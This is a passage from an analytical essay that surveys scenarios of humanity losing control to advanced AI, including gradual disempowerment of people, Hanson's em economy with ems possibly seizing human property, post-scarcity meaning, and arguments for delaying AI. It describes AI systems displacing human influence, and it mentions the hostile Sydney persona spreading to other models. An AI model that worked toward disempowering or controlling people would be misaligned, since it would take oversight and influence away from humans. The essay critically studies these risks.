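The practical objection to all these plans is that people may build superintelligence long before they can join it. Kurzweil himself predicts this order. According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, while people will connect their brains directly to it by 2045. Unimproved humans would therefore share the world with far more intelligent minds for some years, and the danger of losing control would be greatest during that time.

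Moravec estimated that the retina produces a million results ten times a second, and that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each result, or a billion instructions a second. He took the whole brain to do 10,000 times as much work, which would require 10 trillion instructions a second. This estimate assumes that the computer can use any efficient method to get the brain's results. But an upload has to reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to preserve that person, which probably takes far more computing power. It also requires a scanner that nobody has built.

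Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. In 2024 an international team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram alone also doesn't show how each cell behaves or how connections change as the brain learns. Developers of language models don't need this information about the brain, since they train their systems on text.

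A defender of merger can reply that superintelligent machines would solve the remaining problems for us, and the surgeon in Moravec's operation is already a robot. But a patient who lets a superintelligent machine take his brain apart has to be very sure of its intentions. Merger could not be a substitute for solving alignment, because alignment would have to be solved first.

Even people who merged with machines in time might not keep up with AI. In a passage quoted in The New Republic, Kurzweil writes that "cutting humans out of the loop" of AI development will bring stunning progress because computers are so much faster. The same reasoning applies to a merged mind, whose slowest part would be the human brain.

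## Human decline without a revolt

Kurzweil expects AI development to leave people out because computers are faster. Employers might leave people out of other work for the same reason, without any ill will, and humanity could then lose its place in the world without an attack or a machine rebellion. The novelists who imagined this were mostly interested in how dependence on machines would change people's skills and wishes. More recent writers ask what happens to people's power once nobody needs their labour.

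### Forgetting how to repair the Machine

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) puts humanity underground, where each person sits alone in a hexagonal room like a cell in a beehive. Buttons bring food, music and conversation. Vashti, who lectures on music, dislikes travelling and hates being touched. When her son Kuno climbs to the surface without permission, the Machine's repair equipment drags him back down.

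In *The Machine Stops*, the people who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left full directions, but each successor mastered only a part, and people went on serving the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (9)* (2015) reprints the passage in which Kuno warns his mother that the Machine is stopping, and she bursts out laughing. She has noticed odd sighs in the music, but the authorities have referred her to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. People get used to each new fault. Then the Mending Apparatus itself breaks, nobody knows how to mend it, and the whole system fails. Only a few outcasts on the surface survive.

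This disaster takes more than specialisation. No single person today could make a telephone from raw materials either, but someone understands each part, and those people can talk to one another. In Forster's world, people have stopped checking whether the parts still fit together because nothing has required them to for generations, so they can lose a skill without noticing until they need it.

Forster's ending also depends on the Machine being unable to repair itself. A superintelligent machine presumably could, and then Vashti's descendants might live in comfort indefinitely, though they would still be unable to leave or to change anything they disliked.

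### Comfort without freedom, and food without work

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), almost everyone is content. The world government grows people in bottles for five castes, teaches them in their sleep to be glad of their caste, and supplies soma, a drug that brings happiness without a hangover. John, who grew up outside this society, baffles the people around him by demanding the right to be unhappy. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, points out that this includes the right to grow old, fall ill and go hungry, and John claims all of these rights.

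In Huxley's London, dependence has removed the wish for freedom, and with it any pressure for reform. Nearly everyone takes soma, yet only a few misfits think anything is wrong, because the government has also shaped people's idea of a good life. Nobody is likely to tell the Controllers if that idea is mistaken. Banks, by contrast, treated widespread drug use as a warning that people would recognise.

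The government in Huxley's *Brave New World* has no intelligent machines, and it keeps thousands of labour-saving inventions out of use. Mond, one of its leaders, says that when it gave Ireland a four-hour working day, the Irish became restless and took more of the drug soma. The government therefore makes work for people to keep them content.

In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), engineers and managers run America's factories, and a giant computer decides how much of everything to make. Everyone else has a house full of appliances, but most men can choose only between the army and a corps that mends roads. Engineers have recorded the hand movements of Rudy Hertz, a master machinist, and now use the tape to run lathes without him. Bud Calhoun, an engineer, loses his job after inventing a device that does it.

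In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, the workers whom machines have replaced are well fed, but nobody needs them, and they know it. Some of them eventually revolt and smash the machines. Before the revolt is over, a crowd is cheering a man who has repaired a broken drinks machine. Vonnegut suggests that people enjoy building the machines that make them useless, so they would probably make themselves useless again.

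His unneeded citizens have also lost a way to put pressure on their rulers. If the road-menders went on strike, the roads would get worse but the factories would keep running. The government looks after these citizens because the engineers think it should, and the citizens have little to offer if the engineers change their minds.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a general argument on that weakness. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any takeover. The paper argues that institutions serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so neglecting people harms the institutions themselves.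 The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has wages to spend. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A company that insists on human supervision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. People may also give up skills early. A student who expects a machine to take over a profession in ten years won't train for it, and employers won't pay for the training, so human ability could shrink before the machine is ready, whereas Forster's engineers lost their skills after the Machine took over.

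Culture has had a different safeguard, because ideas have needed human believers to spread, and an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread even while it ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, which entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The character did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

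Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, but soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can delay carrying out orders. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers also gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments therefore have less reason to listen to citizens, and can use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. Taxes on AI companies might have the same effect as oil revenue. If AI also ran the police and the army, the government would have less to fear from a revolt.

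Norway, an obvious counterexample, shows that good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on a country's citizens. It was a democracy before it found its great reserves of oil, and it is still one of the most secure in the world. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway is much weaker evidence about a country that needs nothing from its citizens.

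Unlike a deliberate handover, this outcome doesn't require anyone to choose it. A company, voter or government can have a sensible reason for each step it takes. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the three systems would correct one another, because one system's influence on another can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their profits to sway both governments and public opinion.

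They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get what they need to live. The first can turn into the second if something essential is scarce. For example, if a family's income doubles while competition from AI companies raises the price of land a hundredfold, the family can afford only a fiftieth as much land as before, even if films and medical advice cost almost nothing.

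### Whether people would let it happen

People can depend on a system without being disempowered by it. They depend completely on electricity, for example, and still regulate the companies that supply it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case for the first condition than for the second.

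In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would decline so far without resisting. He objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that speeds the decline and omit the feedback that would slow it, such as protest movements. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. When customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank does fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

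He is probably right that the change wouldn't be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop it, and answer mainly that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and opinion. That would make resistance harder, but not impossible. But resistance could also fail. A general strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance would be much weaker if it came late. A country that held back alone would also risk falling behind its rivals.

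The number of people in work may be a poor measure of how far human decline has progressed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in these teams mostly pass on the assistant's judgements, and the teams still outperform people working unaided, important work could drift away from human values while many people are still employed.

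### Minds that enjoy nothing

Competition could also change what kinds of mind exist. In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom suggests that music, jokes and play survived partly because they were useful to our ancestors, for instance as a way to show health and intelligence to mates and allies. A future mind might prove its abilities more easily with a certificate from a testing company. Minds that spent no time singing would then have an advantage over those that did.

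In one of Bostrom's scenarios, minds do nothing but work and enjoy none of it. In another, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until nobody is conscious even as the economy keeps growing. He treats both as dystopias, though whether a world without experience could have any value is a separate question.

A small difference in growth is enough to produce this result. Two groups of minds might begin with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and its wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on pleasure and its wealth grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years the first group is about 96 times as rich as the second, which holds about 1 per cent of the total. But the second group has also become enormously richer, and could still be enjoying itself. It disappears only if its rivals take something it can't do without, such as energy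 or space.

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a single decision-making power, human or machine, at the top of the world order. It could tax minds that gave up enjoyment and support those that kept it. It would have to exist before the joyless minds were strong enough to prevent it, and such a power could also become a tyranny.

### Hanson's age of em

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has described this kind of competition in the most detail. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes that engineers learn to upload human minds before they can build human-level AI in any other way. An em, short for emulation, is an uploaded mind that its owner can copy and run at different speeds. Uploading now looks unlikely to come first, but much of Hanson's economics applies to any worker that can be copied.

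The typical em runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, so it finishes an eight-hour day in about 29 seconds. The economy doubles every month or so. The era lasts only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. Hanson told MIT IDE that he doesn't know what would follow it.

He has two arguments for such fast growth. The economy began growing many times faster when people moved from foraging to farming, and again when they moved from farming to industry. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. He also points out that a 3D printer can print about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. If the economy doubled every month, it would be 4,096 (2¹²) times larger after a year.

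The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), calls monthly doubling Hanson's craziest claim. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from planning rules to raw materials, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Caplan's argument is stronger. Two earlier jumps in the growth rate are very little evidence for the size of a third, and an economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential part allows. But Hanson's conclusion about wages doesn't depend on monthly doubling.

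### Why pay falls to the cost of running a worker

That conclusion goes back to Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). When someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer, she may well agree if she thinks the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy.

Suppose a copyable lawyer costs 1 dollar an hour to run and does work worth 50 dollars an hour. The first copy brings in 49 dollars an hour more than it costs, so other people make copies too, and pay falls because clients can choose among many identical lawyers. Even when pay has fallen to 2 dollars, a new copy brings in 1 dollar more than it costs, so copying stays worthwhile until pay gets close to 1 dollar. A human lawyer who needs 10 dollars an hour for food and rent can't live on that.

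Pay would stay slightly above the running cost because, as Hanson told Gizmodo, it must also cover each copy's share of the training and whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training the lawyer cost 200,000 dollars and a million copies split that cost, each copy's share would be only 20 cents. In his book, Hanson expects almost all wages to be at most about four times the cost of running an em, which here would be about 4 dollars.

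The example assumes that nobody restricts copying. Hanson thinks global limits could keep wages up, but only with strong surveillance, because one country that allowed copying could undercut the rest. The example also assumes that factories can keep supplying hardware and power at the same price. If a shortage raised the cost of running the lawyer to 15 dollars an hour, a human who needed 10 could still compete. The example doesn't require most uploads to accept low pay, since a few willing ones could fill a whole profession with their copies.

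Finally, the copies must be able to replace people, not just help them. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise because people get more done with their help. Wages can fall later, when machines take over most jobs, so rising wages today don't rule out a decline. Some human jobs might survive even then, because clients may prefer a human priest or nurse, but it is hard to see how these could employ everyone.

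### Living on capital

Low wages hurt people who live on them but would benefit anyone with another income, because contracts that used to cost 50 dollars would now cost about 1. Hanson expects ems to spend roughly as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. If those two expenses account for the whole dollar in the example, about 50 cents goes to whoever owns the hardware, and a person who owned enough to run 20 lawyers would receive about 10 dollars an hour without working.

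Humans would own everything when the em era began, so Hanson hopes they could live as its retirees, with their wealth growing rapidly even as their share of the total fell. He says they would be rich "collectively", but a person with no savings would own no part of the new economy, however large it became.

Caplan objects to Hanson calling such people marginal. If subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the world's assets today, he argues, we would think of them as its masters. But owners don't always keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

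Ems might also seize what humans own. Hanson thinks they would hesitate, because they would rely on the same laws and banks as humans and would one day be retirees themselves. Caplan replies that ems would have many chances to change their minds. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40 per cent in every human year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the risk would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). Even the lower figure is alarming, though the 0.5 per cent is only a supposition. In a later exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson said that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could guarantee little.

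### Whether poor ems would have good lives

Most ems would be poor and would work perhaps twelve hours of their day, but Hanson thinks their lives would be worth living. They need not feel hunger, pain or exhaustion, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Because nearly all of them would be poor, poverty would not carry the shame it does in a rich country. Most would be short-lived copies that end after a single task, but Hanson expects ems to think of this as forgetting part of a day rather than dying.

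In a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander expected employers to drug and edit ems until they cared only about their work, which is close to Bostrom's fear. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this underestimates how useful ordinary human traits are. He argues that workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and friendship helps people work together. He adds that we already admire people who work extremely hard, including Alexander, who was writing long essays while working full-time as a psychiatrist.

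This is a good reply as long as nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, which Hanson assumes. If engineers later found a way to get the benefits of friendship without friendship itself, competition would favour it, and he admits he can't give long-term assurances.

Another problem, according to Caplan, is that employers might threaten ems with pain. Hanson replies that employers hardly ever use pain in advanced jobs today, which suggests that it doesn't work. But Caplan points out that free workers would quit, and Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard partly because they feared execution. Whether ems had good lives would therefore depend heavily on whether they had the right to leave.

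### Redistribution

Governments could share the gains so that people without capital or wages still had an income. In a 1994 article, Hanson recommends accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, rather than trying to delay them. There would probably be enough money to share. Even if the economy grew only tenfold, far less than he predicts, a 10 per cent tax would raise as much as the whole world produces now.

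Governments are less certain to keep paying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would leave people who have lost their economic influence dependent on the government for their income just as it stopped needing them. The government could then threaten to cut off anyone who opposed it. A country that taxed AI companies heavily might also lose them to one that didn't.

Pensioners are a partial answer to this, since many governments pay them generously although most no longer work. But pensioners vote, and so do the workers who support them and expect to grow old. Soldiers and police officers also have parents. If nobody worked and machines did the policing, people would have only the vote to protect them, and only as long as the government respected the result.

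Governments could instead give every citizen shares in AI companies, which would be harder to take away than a yearly payment. Courts would still need to protect the shares, but owners would have some say in what the companies did. People would be best able to demand shares while employers and armies still needed them.

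## Abundance and the question of what people would live for

If people secured a share of what machines produce, they could live in post-scarcity, a condition in which material goods are so plentiful that nobody needs to work to have them. Optimists hoped for this long before computers existed, and most of them thought the hard part would be achieving it. Some philosophers have worried more about what people would do once they had it.

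### Machines in place of slaves

In "The Soul of Man under Socialism" (1891), later republished as *The Soul of Man*, Oscar Wilde agreed with the ancient Greeks that civilisation needs slaves, because somebody has to do the dull and dirty work if others are to think and make beautiful things. Since human slavery is wrong, he wanted machines to be the slaves. They would mine coal, clean the streets and run messages on wet days while people read, made things or admired the world.

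Wilde attached the condition that everyone own the machines, so that everyone would benefit. In his own time, he wrote, one man owned a machine that did the work of five hundred men, who went hungry as a result.

Wilde's evidence that people would use their leisure well was a list of writers with private means, including Byron, Shelley and Victor Hugo, who never did a day's work for hire. But he picked them because they succeeded, and most people with private incomes have written nothing worth reading. He also gave the machines only "unintellectual labour" and left people to make all the beautiful things, but machines that write poems would take over that work too.

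### Keynes's forecast and what happened

The economist John Maynard Keynes also looked at people who lived without working, and they depressed him. He published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in October 1930, during a slump, after giving it as a lecture in Madrid that June. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and that the struggle for subsistence, which had occupied every earlier generation, would be over or nearly over.

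Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week as a way of sharing out what work remained, because he thought people would be unhappy with none. Three hours a day, he wrote, would satisfy "the old Adam in most of us". People often misremember the proposal as a forecast of how much work would still be necessary.

Keynes's forecast of living standards has come true. Income per person in Britain is now roughly five times what it was in 1930, and in the United States it has risen further. This happened even though Keynes had wrongly assumed that there would be no important wars and no important growth in population.

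The fifteen-hour week didn't arrive. A full-time British worker worked about 47 hours a week around 1930 and works about 37 now. If income has risen fivefold while hours have fallen by a fifth, an hour's work produces a little over six times as much as it did then. Working fifteen hours a week would therefore pay for about twice the average living standard of 1930, but hardly anyone has chosen to do that.

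Keynes foresaw part of the reason. He distinguished needs we feel whatever our neighbours have, such as hunger, from needs we satisfy only by being ahead of them, and admitted that the second kind might have no limit. He seems to have underestimated how far the first kind would grow to include things like antibiotics and brain scans, which nobody in 1930 felt the lack of. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* adds that the well-off took most of the gains in productivity after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. That explains why many people couldn't afford to work less, but not why so many lawyers and bankers still work very long hours when they could afford not to.

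Abundance evidently brings leisure only if people prefer time to goods and their employers let them work less. Germany and the United States are both rich, but Germans average about 1,340 hours of work a year and Americans about 1,800, so law and custom must matter a good deal.

Keynes predicted an age of leisure and dreaded it. He thought the rich of his day were an advance guard for everyone else, and that most of those without duties or ties had "failed disastrously" to live well. This was only his impression, and better evidence is more encouraging. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But an earlier study found that Swedish winners cut their work only modestly, so these results show the benefits of money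 rather than of idleness.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), hopes mainly for better health. He took his title from Brautigan's poem. The essay describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a system cleverer than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He predicts that it would do 50 to 100 years' worth of biology in that time, roughly because:

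1. Most progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
2. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck.
3. Many come years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
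4. Many don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.
5. So a huge number of brilliant AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. Intelligence also can't make up for missing data, predict chaotic systems far ahead or break the laws of physics. An AI that respected people would also have to work within their laws and habits.

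How much progress ten years would bring depends on how far the rest of biology would speed up with the big discoveries. Amodei says these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. If they accounted for exactly half, and the other half continued at its old pace, ten years would bring 50 + 5 = 55 years of progress instead of 100. He thinks nearly everything else follows from the big discoveries, which would justify the higher figure, but manufacturing a drug and persuading people to take it are slow for other reasons.

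The benefits he expects include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, 95 per cent less cancer, cures for most mental illness and a lifespan of 150. He calls the last "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. This is his weakest argument because, as he notes himself, that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. No one is known to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. For people to reach 150, doctors would have to slow ageing itself, and nobody could confirm within ten years that they had done it.

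Amodei is less confident outside medicine. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, which would multiply incomes about sixfold in a decade. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he later described the 2024 essay as a dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. In 2026 he called on the industry to slow down.

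"Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Dario Amodei, spends one paragraph on what people would live for, and he says he is brief because he lacks clear answers. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't much mind. He enjoys swimming and video games even though others are better at them, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. He adds that people could still spend years on a hard project, as they do now when they take up research.

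He is surely right about swimming. Research is a harder case, because someone who studies a disease usually wants to cure it, and she might feel foolish working for ten years on a cure that a machine could supply in an afternoon.

### Fake jobs and free castles

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects people to go on having jobs of a kind. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, as robots build more robots and data centres and the cost of intelligence falls towards the cost of electricity. He thinks whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that people will still find things to do for each other, because we care about other people and not much about machines. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us already have fake jobs. He hopes the jobs of the far future will look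 even more fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them.

Chess gives him some support, since crowds still follow human grandmasters whom any good program would beat, but very few people make a living from it. The farmer would also be wrong about many of us. An accountant may look idle to him, but somebody pays her because they need the accounts. If nobody needed them, her work would be a hobby, and she would be paid only if someone decided to keep paying her. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects to the tone of the whole essay, which he thinks tries to reassure people when the default outcome is clearly not fine.

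Musk proposes that the federal government pay everyone, whether or not they have a job. In an April 2026 post, which Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduces, he called for cheques large enough to be a "universal HIGH INCOME". He said they would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce goods far faster than the money supply grew. Later that year, he told an investment conference that a superintelligence could make anyone a castle "as a side project". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* points out that his quoted remarks give no figure for the income, no source of funds and no date.

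Musk's reasoning about inflation is correct but incomplete. Average prices depend roughly on how much money people spend and how many goods there are to buy. If output doubles while spending rises by half, prices fall by a quarter. But his prediction depends on output growing that fast, and doing so before the cheques go out. Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls the prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

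Musk goes further in Rogelberg (2026), *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*, and predicts the end of money. That seems unlikely even if robots can make anything. A superintelligence might build everyone a castle, but only one castle can stand on the rock above Edinburgh, and people need some way to decide who gets it. Musk cites the Culture novels as an inspiration, but in one of them, *Look to Windward*, so many people want tickets to a concert that they more or less reinvent money to trade them.

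The economist Ioana Marinescu, whom Rogelberg quotes, worries that those who profit from AI will ask why they should pay for everyone else. People whose labour nobody needed would have little bargaining power to make them pay. According to Rogelberg, Altman has given up on a basic income and now favours "collective ownership", which is close to the condition Wilde set in 1891. Musk apparently expects people to depend on the goodwill of the machines as well. Beppe Grillo's blog, in an Italian account of Musk's July interview with The Economist's editor, reports that Musk thinks humans are unlikely to be in control.

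### Suits's Utopians

If all this were settled fairly, people would face the problem of Amodei's researcher. The philosopher Bernard Suits described someone much like her in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue in which Aesop's idle grasshopper defends a life of play.

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf. Suits then imagines a Utopia where machines make any object on mental command, nobody has psychological troubles and scientists have discovered everything. One resident, Striver, misses work and takes up carpentry, though machines could give him a house at once. Another, Seeker, works on scientific problems whose answers he could look up. Both accept obstacles they could avoid, so both are playing games. Suits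 concludes that games are all the Utopians have left to do, and that a life of playing them is therefore the ideal we are really working towards.

The first conclusion is too strong, since talking to a friend or watching the sea isn't an attempt to overcome anything. Suits himself has doubts about the second. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people can't bear to think that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than houses built by machines, and Utopia falls apart.

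### Obstacles that nobody can switch off

Seeker's problem may be that he can stop whenever he likes. Yudkowsky tried to design something less optional in Fun Theory, a series of essays he published on LessWrong in 2008 and 2009. He asked what kind of future would be worth living in for a very long time, and thought enjoyment was not enough. He discusses a character in Egan's *Permutation City* who alters his own mind to love carving table legs, and has made more than 160,000 of them. Yudkowsky thinks a good life needs real novelty, which means learning things that change how one thinks, and that people would have to grow more intelligent over the centuries to keep finding it.

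He also dislikes the Culture, because its Minds leave humans nothing important to do. He suggests that a superintelligence might instead change the background rules of the world, as if improving the laws of nature, and then let people succeed or fail by their own efforts. They could not call for help each time something went wrong.

This gives effort a point that Seeker's research lacks, but someone has to decide how badly people may fail. Few would object if the rules let a man lose his business, but everyone would want different rules if they let his child drown when a machine could have saved her. As the rules prevent more misfortunes, life becomes more like a game again.

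### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) separates two conditions that other writers treat as one. In a post-work world, nobody needs a job, but people still have reasons to make an effort. They exercise to keep fit, study to learn French and shop carefully to find curtains they like. Many retired people already live this way. In what Bostrom calls a post-instrumental world, even these efforts would be unnecessary. A drug would keep people fit, a brain procedure would teach them French, and a machine would choose curtains they liked better than any they would have found themselves. Nobody has lived like that, so contented pensioners and lottery winners are evidence only about a post-work world.

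Bostrom proposes five sources of value that could survive in a world of abundance. The first is pleasure. The second is the quality of experience, such as close attention to something beautiful or true. The third is activities that people do for their own sake, and the fourth is purposes that they adopt to have something to strive for, as Suits's game players do. The fifth is involvement in relationships, traditions and communities, which can give people things to do that they didn't invent for themselves.

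Raising a child is a good test of these proposals, and Bostrom himself discusses parenting. A father might have a machine that would raise his daughter better than he would. It would never lose its temper, respond the moment she cried, and explain fractions more clearly than he can.

Pleasure gives a father no reason to raise his daughter himself, because a drug could give him the same joy without a daughter. Suits's answer is worse, because a father who refuses the machine's help in order to have a challenge also handicaps his daughter, who never agreed to the challenge. A golfer who refuses to carry the ball handicaps only himself. Yudkowsky's rules might keep such machines out of every home, but then children would be worse off for the sake of their parents' sense of purpose.

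Bostrom's fifth source does better because it separates the tasks from the relationship. The machine can teach the fractions and get up at night without anyone losing much. But if the girl wants a bedtime story from her father, a better storyteller can't give her what she wants. Her wish gives him a reason to make an effort for her sake, and no machine can remove that reason.

### Whether chosen purposes are hollow

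Critics of utopias of abundance say that a purpose is hollow if someone adopts it merely to have one. He has chosen it in a way that someone dying of thirst doesn't choose to want water, and he knows that he could have picked another and that nothing bad will happen if he gives up. The Utopians in the Grasshopper's vision evidently felt the same way as these critics.

Bostrom gives several answers. Some goals exclude help by their nature, so a person who wants to climb a mountain unaided has to climb it herself. Technology could also give people a desire for a goal so strong and lasting that the goal would no longer feel optional. Other people can supply purposes too. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, you have a reason to practise that you didn't make up, and you can't hand the singing to a machine. Traditions may work the same way, for example if honouring the dead counts only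 when their descendants do it.

The answer about implanted desires is the least attractive, since it also describes the man with the table legs. The answer about other people is much better, and it suggests that critics are wrong to think a purpose is hollow because it was chosen. Couples choose to have children, but few people think this makes parenthood hollow, because the child would suffer if the parents gave up. A purpose is serious when someone else would lose something if it were dropped. This fits Keynes's remark about the rich, since he thought the ones who had failed were those with "no associations or duties or ties".

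The answer requires people to keep wanting things from each other, not just from machines. Asimov's settlers, surrounded by robots, had largely stopped doing so. If a machine has comforted a girl better than her father has since she was born, she might not much want his story.

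## Refusing or delaying intelligent machines

People who dislike all these futures can decide not to build the machines. Butler called for a war to the death against machines in 1863, in the same letter in which he described them as our successors. He wanted "every machine of every sort" destroyed. If critics replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that only proved "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

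Depending on machines doesn't prove that they have enslaved us, since people can't give up farming either, and few feel enslaved by it. But Butler had a good point about timing. The writer in *Erewhon* who opposes the machines admits that rebelling against them will cause enormous suffering, and argues that waiting would cause more.

The Erewhonians took this advice. They destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years and made further invention a crime. They settled on that figure after years of wrangling over a mangle, a device for pressing laundry, which was slightly too new to be spared. Butler is making fun of them, but any partial ban needs a cut-off, and a somewhat arbitrary one can still work, as speed limits do. Enforcement did the Erewhonians more harm. A civil war over machinery is said to have killed half the population, and the winners wiped out all opposition.

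### Herbert's Butlerian Jihad

In Herbert's *Dune*, humans destroyed all thinking machines more than ten thousand years before the story begins, in a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad. Their scripture still forbids anyone to make a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". In the 1965 novel, a member of a powerful religious order explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". The prequels co-written by Herbert's son Brian instead describe a revolt against robot masters, which is also what many readers assume happened.

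On this account, solving alignment would not remove the reason for the ban. A perfectly obedient machine is exactly what a tyrant wants.

In Herbert's novel, the Jihad takes one means of domination away from the powerful, but they find others, so the ban doesn't make people free. Human specialists do the work of computers. An emperor and noble houses rule, and some of the houses keep slaves. A guild that controls all travel between the stars has power over everyone.

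### Jonas and the worse forecast

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas supplied a principle that could justify such a ban, though he was thinking more about genetic engineering and damage to the environment than about computers. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Modern technology can affect the whole Earth and all later generations, often irreversibly.
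2. Our power to cause such effects has outgrown our ability to predict them.
3. People may gamble with their own lives, and can hardly avoid some risk to others, but nobody may stake the existence of everyone.
4. Humanity has a duty to continue, so no generation may consent to its end.
5. So when a serious forecast says that a technology could end humanity, it should outweigh a more hopeful forecast, even a likelier one.

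Jonas allowed one exception. A leader may risk everything to save a nation from destruction, but not to make a tolerable life better.

The case for delay is strongest with intelligent machines because the two mistakes are so unequal. If people wait ten years for a machine that would have been safe, they lose ten years of its benefits, but if they build one that kills everybody, nobody is left to learn from the mistake.

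Refusal might be fatal too. If only a superintelligence could stop a coming plague, Jonas's rule would forbid both building the machine and not building it, and people would have to go back to comparing probabilities. Jonas could reply that humanity has survived natural dangers for about 300,000 years. If these had carried even a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, the chance of lasting so long would have been less than one in a trillion. This is a good reply about natural plagues and asteroids, but it doesn't cover nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which have existed for less than a century.

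### Joy's relinquishment

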